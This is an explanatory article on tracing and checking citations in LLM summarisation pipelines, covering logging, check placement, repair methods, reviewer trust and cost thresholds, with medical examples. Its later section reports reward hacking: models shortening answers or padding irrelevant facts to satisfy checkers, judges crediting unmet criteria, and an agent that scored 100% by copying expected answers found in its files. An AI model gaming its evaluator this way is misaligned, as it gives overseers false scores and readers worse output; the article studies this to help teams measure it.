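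| What goes wrong | Rate |
|---|---|
| The quotation doesn't support the claim | 10%, or 6% after filtering |
| The model adds a wrong name, time or place when it rewrites the claim to stand alone | 12% |
| The program finds the quotation in the wrong part of the document | 4% |
| The program merges claims that aren't equivalent | 3% |
| The program leaves equivalent claims apart | 21% |
| The model fails to extract an important fact | 19% |

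The last figure is the most worrying for high-stakes work, since the writing model never receives a fact that the first step missed. When Guan switched to the open model Llama 3.1 70B, the share of quotations the program could locate fell from 97% to about 90%. The program drops claims it can't locate, so a weaker model produces more omissions even though every remaining link still works.

Citation precision, as measured by an independent checker, was 84% for the finished summaries, 76% for a method that selects quotations first, and 59% for a model that cites passages as it writes. Human annotators judged 89%, 82% and 68% of the claims fully supported, respectively, and took an average of 9, 14 and 31 seconds to check each one. Most of the time saved came from citing exact spans instead of whole passages, which the quotation-first method also does. The annotators saw only the cited text,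 so they could not have noticed if another note contradicted it.

Guan also tested a version that assigned citations after writing and kept everything else the same. Its citation precision was 79%, only five points lower, but 11% of its sentences had no citation. Carrying the labels along therefore mainly prevents missing citations. It also makes tracing much easier, because a stage check can start from the recorded spans instead of searching for them.

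### What each stage should record

Hirsch and colleagues had to write a separate program for each system to reconstruct what its agents had received. AI-Q's orchestrator received findings from its researcher agents both as messages and as files, so the program for AI-Q had to work out which agent had last written each file. MS-Agent cut long pages to 50,000 characters before summarising them. Anyone who later checks such a summary against the full page may blame the model for missing something it never received.

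The log should therefore contain the text that actually went into each model call. This is a reasonable minimum, with an example from a stage that writes notes on the apixaban record:

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Run, stage and time | Run 418, note writing, 25 March, 09:14 |
| Each input, with its ID and exact text | Notes A, B and C, as the model received them |
| Each output, sentence by sentence, with IDs | N3: "Apixaban stopped on 14 March after a gastrointestinal bleed." |
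| Links from each output sentence to its inputs | N3 → Note C, characters 0 to 48 |
| Date of each document and of the information in it | Note C: both 14 March |
| Model version, prompt version and settings | Model X, note prompt 7, temperature 0 |
| Anything the stage cut, dropped or couldn't read | None |
| Each check, with its version, evidence and verdict | Support check 4: N3 supported by Note C |

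Later stages should link to the IDs of earlier outputs, so that software can trace a sentence back to its sources. Storing each text once, under a fingerprint of its contents, avoids keeping dozens of copies. The log contains any private information in the sources, so it needs the same protection as the sources.

A builder can use the same log to trace an omission. There is no faulty sentence to trace back from, so the builder works forwards from the first stage. If the summary doesn't mention the gastrointestinal bleed, the builder looks for it in each stage's output in order, and the first stage without it is the one that dropped it. If the bleed never appears, the search step probably failed to fetch Note C.

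### Where to place checks on a limited budget

Some checks need no model and cost almost nothing, so they belong at every handover. Software can confirm that every label leads to a stored span, that quotations match the source, and that the numbers and dates in an output also appear in its input. (A calculated number will fail the last test, so the stage should record how it got it.)

The next priority is a final check against the whole record of any claims that could do serious harm if wrong, such as claims about current drugs, allergies or legal deadlines. This check still works if a stage check was too lenient or a log is incomplete.

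The rest of the budget should go where it removes the most errors for the money:

value of a check = errors it could catch × share it catches × share the system then corrects ÷ cost

The first term should count only errors that would otherwise reach the reader. In this invented example, each check compares a stage with its own inputs:

| Check after | Errors per 100 summaries that begin there and reach the reader | Caught | Corrected once caught | Errors removed | Cost per 100 summaries | Errors removed per dollar |
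|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | 40 | 75% | 80% | 24 | $20 | 1.2 |
| Draft | 60 | 50% | 80% | 24 | $10 | 2.4 |
| Edit | 10 | 60% | 90% | 5.4 | $5 | 1.1 |

The drafting stage comes first, although its check catches a smaller share of the errors than either of the other two. If some errors are much more dangerous than others, they should count for more in the first column.

The calculation also explains why general advice about where to place checks can be wrong for a particular system. Singh and Pawar recommend checking the first handover, but they planted all their false figures just before it. In AI-Q, a builder who knew only the agents' error rates would check the researcher, which was wrong 70.8% of the time. Yet about 200 final errors were traced to the orchestrator and only 35 to the researcher. It is therefore worthwhile to trace a few dozen reports before adding any checks.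 The builder should repeat the trace after each fix, because removing the orchestrator's errors will expose earlier errors that they had hidden.

A check can also do harm if it takes resources from the writing. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a verifier and one retry share a fixed token budget with the stage they check. Checking helps if the error rate after the check and retry is no higher than it would be if the stage had spent all the tokens on writing. Suppose a stage gets 3% of claims wrong with the full budget and 4% when it has to share. If the check and retry together remove half the errors, 2% remain, which is better than the 3% without a check. If they remove only a fifth, 3.2% remain, which is worse.

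Claims don't all need the same check. *BudgetVerify* (2026) trains a program to send each answer to a financial question to a cheap, medium or expensive level of checking. Across six models, this cost less than always using the expensive level and came close to its accuracy. In some settings it matched or beat that accuracy, possibly because the strongest verifier sometimes changed answers that were already right. For a medical summary, a simple version would send doses, negations and claims that combine several notes to the expensive check, and exact quotations to a string match.

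## Correcting, withholding or escalating a summary that fails

A flag doesn't help a reader until the system or a person acts on it. Suppose a checker flags the claim "The patient takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily" in the summary of 25 March. There are five ways to respond:

| Action | Result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | "The patient has had bleeding [B, C]." | The doctor learns nothing about the drug. |
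| Replace it with a quotation | "Apixaban stopped after a gastrointestinal bleed." [C] | The program may quote Note A instead, which shares more words with the claim. |
| Rewrite it | "The patient took apixaban until 14 March." | The new sentence may contain a new error. |
| Withhold the summary | The doctor gets the three notes. | Reading a long record takes time, and the doctor may miss something. |
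| Send it to a person | A pharmacist reads the notes and corrects the claim. | Review costs money, and the pharmacist may approve the claim without checking. |

Deleting a flagged sentence is most dangerous when the flag is wrong. If a correct summary says that treatment ended and the checker wrongly flags that sentence, deleting it makes the patient appear to still be on 2.5 mg, and a second support check will not catch the error.

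### Three repair methods compared

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared deletion, replacement and rewriting on RAGTruth. A trained detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers, and a program split these into 7,926 claims. A verifier, the open model Qwen-2.5-32B, then gave each claim a support score from 0 to 1. The 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5 went to repair:

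- **Deletion** removed all of them.
- **Replacement** substituted the fragment of the source that overlapped most with the claim. If the fragment failed a second check, the program deleted the claim.
- **Rewriting** had a smaller model correct the claim. If the new version failed the second check, the program tried replacement and then deletion.

The second check looked for numbers, dates and names that were not in the source, and ran the verifier again.

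One claim gave the date of a woman's arrest, which was not in the source, and her possible prison term, which was. Deletion removed both details, while the other two methods kept the prison term. In one serious error, replacement swapped a claim about a restaurant's pleasant ambience for a complaint about its menu, and the study's retention measure counted this as content kept.

Three LLM judges from different model families assessed the results. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each judge found unsupported content:

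| | Unrepaired | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| **Claims kept** | 100 | 62.0 | 71.6 | 79.3 |

All three judges found fewer faulty answers after every kind of repair and ranked the methods in the same order, but they disagreed widely about the size of the improvement. Gemma rated nearly every answer faulty, so its results had little room to change. The Qwen judge measured the largest gains, possibly because it is the same model as the verifier and the pipeline had removed the claims that this model flagged. The methods also overlap in practice, since the rewriting method still deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 claims because most rewrites and replacements failed.

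The pipeline also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that RAGTruth's human annotators had labelled clean. Deletion removed about a quarter of the text of these answers. Some of the edits may have fixed errors that the annotators missed, but the judges' verdicts can't show whether they did, because the judges flagged 74% to 98% of the clean answers before any repair.

The verifier is the likely cause. Mulakkayala and colleagues could compare 6,921 of its verdicts with the human annotations. The verifier flagged 86% of the claims with an annotated error, but about 60% of the claims it sent for repair had no annotated error (precision 0.401).

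### Why deletion scores well

A judge in this study labelled an answer faulty if it found even one unsupported passage. Removing text therefore nearly always makes a faulty label less likely, whether or not the text was wrong. For example, if an answer has ten claims and a judge has an independent 10% chance of objecting to each, the answer has a 65% chance of failing. Deleting four of the claims at random lowers that chance to 47%.

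In the study, deletion removed 38% of the claims, so some of its gain would probably have appeared even if the verifier had picked claims at random. A fair test would compare each repair method with random deletion of the same amount of text, and credit the method only with the improvement beyond that.

The test would also need human raters who don't know which version they are reading. Mulakkayala and colleagues recommend that several annotators rate each version for factual support, completeness, helpfulness, fluency and overall preference. For high-stakes summaries, the test should also count the required facts each repair removes and the correct claims it damages. It should include answers the detector passed too, because the detector missed 203 answers with annotated errors, and no repair method was tried on them.

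Until such evidence exists, the cautious choice is to delete only minor details about which a full search of the sources finds nothing. When the sources contain the right information, the system can quote it or rewrite the sentence, then check the new sentence against the whole record. If the system removes a statement about something the reader needs to know, it should leave a visible note, such as "Current anticoagulant: not confirmed, see Notes A to C".

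The number of correction attempts needs a limit. When Rao and colleagues let GPT-5-nano correct its own web addresses, 48 fabricated ones remained after as many as 14 rounds.

### When a claim is worth a reviewer's time

Whether to send a claim to a person depends on three quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the claim is wrong.
- *H* is the average harm if a wrong claim reaches the reader.
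- *C* is the cost of reviewing one claim.

Without review, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. If the reviewer catches every error, review prevents all of this harm at a cost of *C*, so it is worthwhile when:

*pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *H*

A reviewer who catches only a share *r* of the errors prevents less harm, so the threshold rises to *C* / (*rH*).

The difficult part is finding *p*, because a checker's score is usually not a probability. The figures that Mulakkayala and colleagues published for different thresholds make it possible to work out how often claims in each range of scores had an annotated error:

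| Support score | Claims | With an annotated error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 2,050 | 952 | 46% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 534 | 83 | 16% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 731 | 63 | 9% |
| 0.9 and above | 3,606 | 108 | 3% |

If the scores were true probabilities of support, more than 90% of the claims in the first row would be wrong. The shares in the table come from answers that a detector had already flagged, and they would be lower for a summariser that rarely makes mistakes, so a team should build a similar table from its own labelled claims.

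Suppose a summary states a patient's current dose of a blood thinner, and a pharmacist needs two minutes to check it, which costs $4. Most wrong doses cause no injury, but a few lead to a stroke or a serious bleed. If the average harm from a wrong dose is $2,000, the threshold for checking is 4 / 2,000, or 0.2%. Even claims in the best row of the table are wrong fifteen times as often, so the pharmacist should check every current dose, whatever score the checker gives it. The checker can still help by finding the relevant notes.

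The stakes are low for a policy analyst who receives a daily digest of local news. An error costs $5 on average, mostly in wasted time, and a review costs $1, so a claim is worth reviewing only if it has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Only claims that score below 0.1 meet that threshold. A team that treated the scores as probabilities would review everything below 0.8, including the 534 claims in the second row, where each $1 review would prevent about 78 cents of harm.

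The same reasoning applies to withholding a summary. Suppose no pharmacist is available overnight, and the summary has six unreviewed claims about current treatment, each with a 3% chance of being wrong. The expected harm is 6 × 0.03 × $2,000, or $360. If the summary saves the doctor ten minutes, showing the notes instead is better, unless the doctor would make almost as many mistakes reading them in a hurry.

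All these figures are invented. A hospital may object to putting a price on a stroke, but it makes the same comparison implicitly whenever it decides which claims its pharmacists will check. The result also depends on *r*. Neither decision above changes if the reviewer catches 60% of errors, but at 10% the threshold for the news digest rises to 200%, which no claim can reach, so reviewing the digest wastes money.

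### Citations that readers trust but don't check

Several experiments suggest that *r* may be low when reviewers decide for themselves whether to check citations. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in its answers. The answers had zero, one or five citations, and for some participants the citations were web addresses taken at random from other people's questions.

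Citations raised trust. The researchers report that even random citations did so, though less than valid ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it, but they did so for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), so they read a source for at most that share.

Checking citations appeared to affect trust. When participants had looked at random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. This comparison uses fewer than 193 answers, and people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to look.

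In a larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed AI-written search results to participants from a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Adding references increased trust by the same amount whether the links were valid, broken or invented. But the effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics, and questions about healthcare and vaccines were not among those three. Participants who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the results, so references encourage some checking. However, across the AI conditions, the people who trusted the results most spent the least time evaluating them.

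Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting of the model's confidence. The highlighting reduced trust even when some passages were green, which meant high confidence. A team that plans to mark supported claims in green should therefore test how readers interpret the colour.

*Search Arena* (2025) collected people's preferences between AI search answers. Citations that supported their claims made an answer more popular (coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant citations did so almost as much (0.27).

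Experts may be more discerning. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 choices by researchers between pairs of answers to scientific questions. The researchers slightly preferred answers that had fewer citations and drew on a wider range of sources. In a second, much smaller dataset, they penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list. A reader can notice this fault without opening a source, so the finding doesn't establish that the researchers checked whether the sources supported the text.

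None of these participants had to act on the answers or take responsibility for them, as a doctor does. A team can learn how its own reviewers behave by logging how often they open the evidence before approving a claim.

### PaperTrail: claims beside their evidence

If readers won't open citations, the interface can show them the evidence directly. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that splits a model's answer into claims and shows each one beside the matching claim and evidence from the source papers. It also lists relevant source claims that the answer leaves out.

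They tested it with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words concerning four papers on Mars exploration, using PaperTrail for one and a simpler interface for the other. The simpler interface showed the source text behind a sentence when the participant clicked on it. The results were:

| | Simpler interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
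| Share of the draft left unchanged (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust in the model and usability both fell by a statistically significant amount, but the difference in how much participants edited the model's text was not statistically significant.

Time pressure is a plausible explanation. Participants had about twenty minutes per task, and PaperTrail took an average of 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Others found the screen cluttered. Doctors and lawyers also work under time pressure, so the result is a warning for them, though a faster and simpler tool might do better.

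The measure of reliance has a weakness, though. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not plant errors in the drafts, so it is unclear how much participants should have changed. An unchanged sentence counts as reliance whether the participant checked it and found it correct or left an error in place without reading it. They also excluded participants who finished in under ten minutes without using the tools. That is sensible for a study of the interface, but those people may have relied on the model most.

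Reviewers will probably do better with a narrower task. Guan's annotators, whose only job was to judge whether cited text supported a claim, needed nine seconds per claim when they had exact spans. A system can give a pharmacist a similar task by asking "Is the patient taking apixaban today?" and showing all three notes, with the strongest evidence against the claim first. It should record the pharmacist's answer before it shows the summary's claim or the checker's verdict.

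### What a bank's edit rates leave out

Companies often use the share of summaries that staff leave unedited as evidence of quality. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOSUMM*, describe a system at the British bank NatWest that summarises about 12,000 conversations between customers and advisors a month. More than 300 advisors receive the summaries. During a pilot, they did not consistently give feedback, so the bank began to track their edits instead. Over two weeks and just over 300 summaries, it found:

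| Edit | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| Minor, such as grammar or added context | 8.5% |
| Moderate, changing fewer than five words | 1.5% |
| Major, rewriting sentences with key information | 1% |

An advisor who took part in the conversation is well placed to notice a mistake, but edit rates don't show whether an unedited summary was read and found correct or filed unread. The tool saves about 15 minutes a call, and an advisor who checked each summary closely would lose some of that time. Omissions are especially likely to go unedited, because nothing on the page draws attention to them. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance, since changing "buy" to "sell" is only a moderate edit.

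The bank's automatic detector has not been shown to catch hallucinations reliably. Gupta and colleagues tested it on 76 labelled cases, of which only six or seven contained a hallucination. It classified 75 cases correctly, but with so few hallucinations in the test, a detector that usually misses a third of them could get the same result by luck.

A better estimate requires auditing unedited summaries. Suppose staff correct 25 of 1,000 summaries and leave 890 unedited, and an independent reader then finds serious errors in 5 of 100 unedited ones chosen at random. At that rate, about 45 of the 890 would contain a serious error, so staff would have missed more than they corrected. The team can also estimate *r* by planting known errors in a training exercise and counting how many the reviewers catch.

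### Learning to satisfy the checker

Checkers can also become less reliable because of how a team uses them. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one in ten unsupported claims, and the system rewrites a flagged claim until it passes. If the attempts are independent, an unsupported claim has a 27% chance of passing within three attempts and a 65% chance within ten. The loop selects wordings that the checker gets wrong, even though the checker itself hasn't changed. Training a model against the checker does the same on a larger scale, because it rewards the model for whatever the checker accepts.

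The easiest way for a model to improve its support score is to write less. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta using a program that splits answers into claims and checks them on the web. When they rewarded only the share of supported claims, the model wrote shorter and less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well could lead to correct but irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is said that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

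Their solution was a reward with three parts:

reward = *F* / (*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*R*

Here *T* is the number of claims and *F* the number that are supported. *R* is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. Chen and colleagues report that this cut the share of unsupported claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points and increased the number of supported facts by 23%. However, their final test used the original version of the same checking program, so it could make the same mistakes as the version used in training.

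Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce this method and four others. They trained the same small model with each method and ran the same tests on the results, and no method significantly improved on the starting model overall. With Chen and colleagues' method, 36% of the biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant to the question. Another method, designed for short questions, reduced long answers to a single word. The reproduction used only a tenth of Meta's training steps, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that gains measured with a developer's own checker are not enough evidence that a method works.

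In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how the problem grows during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. For each question, an LLM judge rewarded the model for meeting a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, assessed the same answers but had no part in the training.

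At each step, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS 120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Before training, GPT-4o mini had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS 120B on 92%, so a difference that looks modest on a fixed test had large consequences once a model was learning from the judge.

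The judges made the kinds of mistakes that grounding checkers often make. In about a third of these cases, the judge marked a multi-part criterion as met when the answer met only some of its parts. In another third, it gave credit for something the answer did not state. In most of the rest, it accepted a related idea or a matching topic in place of what the criterion required.

Some problems remained even with a stronger judge. Judges preferred the trained model when they used the criteria, but preferred the original model when they didn't. The criteria mostly rewarded answers for including information, so the trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

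Optimising against a checker can still produce real improvements. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) used error detectors to revise a small Llama model's patient instructions, then trained the model to prefer the revised versions. Clinicians who did not know which method had produced each text counted 29 errors originally, 22 after revision and 15 after training. The fall to 22 could easily be chance, and the researchers reported the best of the detectors they tried for each method, which makes both results look better. The fall to 15 is more convincing. All of it came from additions, which dropped from 21 to 7 while contradictions stayed at 8, a pattern that could not be seen from the support score alone.

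### A separate checker and human audits

The usual remedy is to keep one checker out of training and revision and use it only to measure the results. Its scores can also help decide when to stop. In the runs with GPT-4o mini, the training judge's score kept rising until the end or very near it, while the panel's score peaked partway through. A team that watched only the training judge's score would have kept a worse model.

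The second checker should use a different model and, if possible, a different method, though even then it won't be fully independent. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that the errors a model learned while training against one LLM judge also fooled judges from other model families. LLM judges may also share preferences. All four that Hou and colleagues tested preferred answers with more varied citations, and more strongly than the researchers did, although the judges could not open the sources. A model trained on such preferences could learn to vary its citations without supporting its claims any better.

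People therefore need to audit a random sample of the output after each round of training or each change to the repair loop. They should check length, relevance and missing facts as well as support, since quality tends to drop in those first three areas.

Each audit needs fresh material. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a team that adjusted its judge until it agreed with human labels on 80% of 15 software projects. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%, which implies about 41% on the 39 projects not used for the adjustment. The system must also have no access to the labels. In the same paper, an agent that reviewed contracts scored 100% by copying the expected answers, which it had found in its files. Without access to those files, it scored 68.1%.
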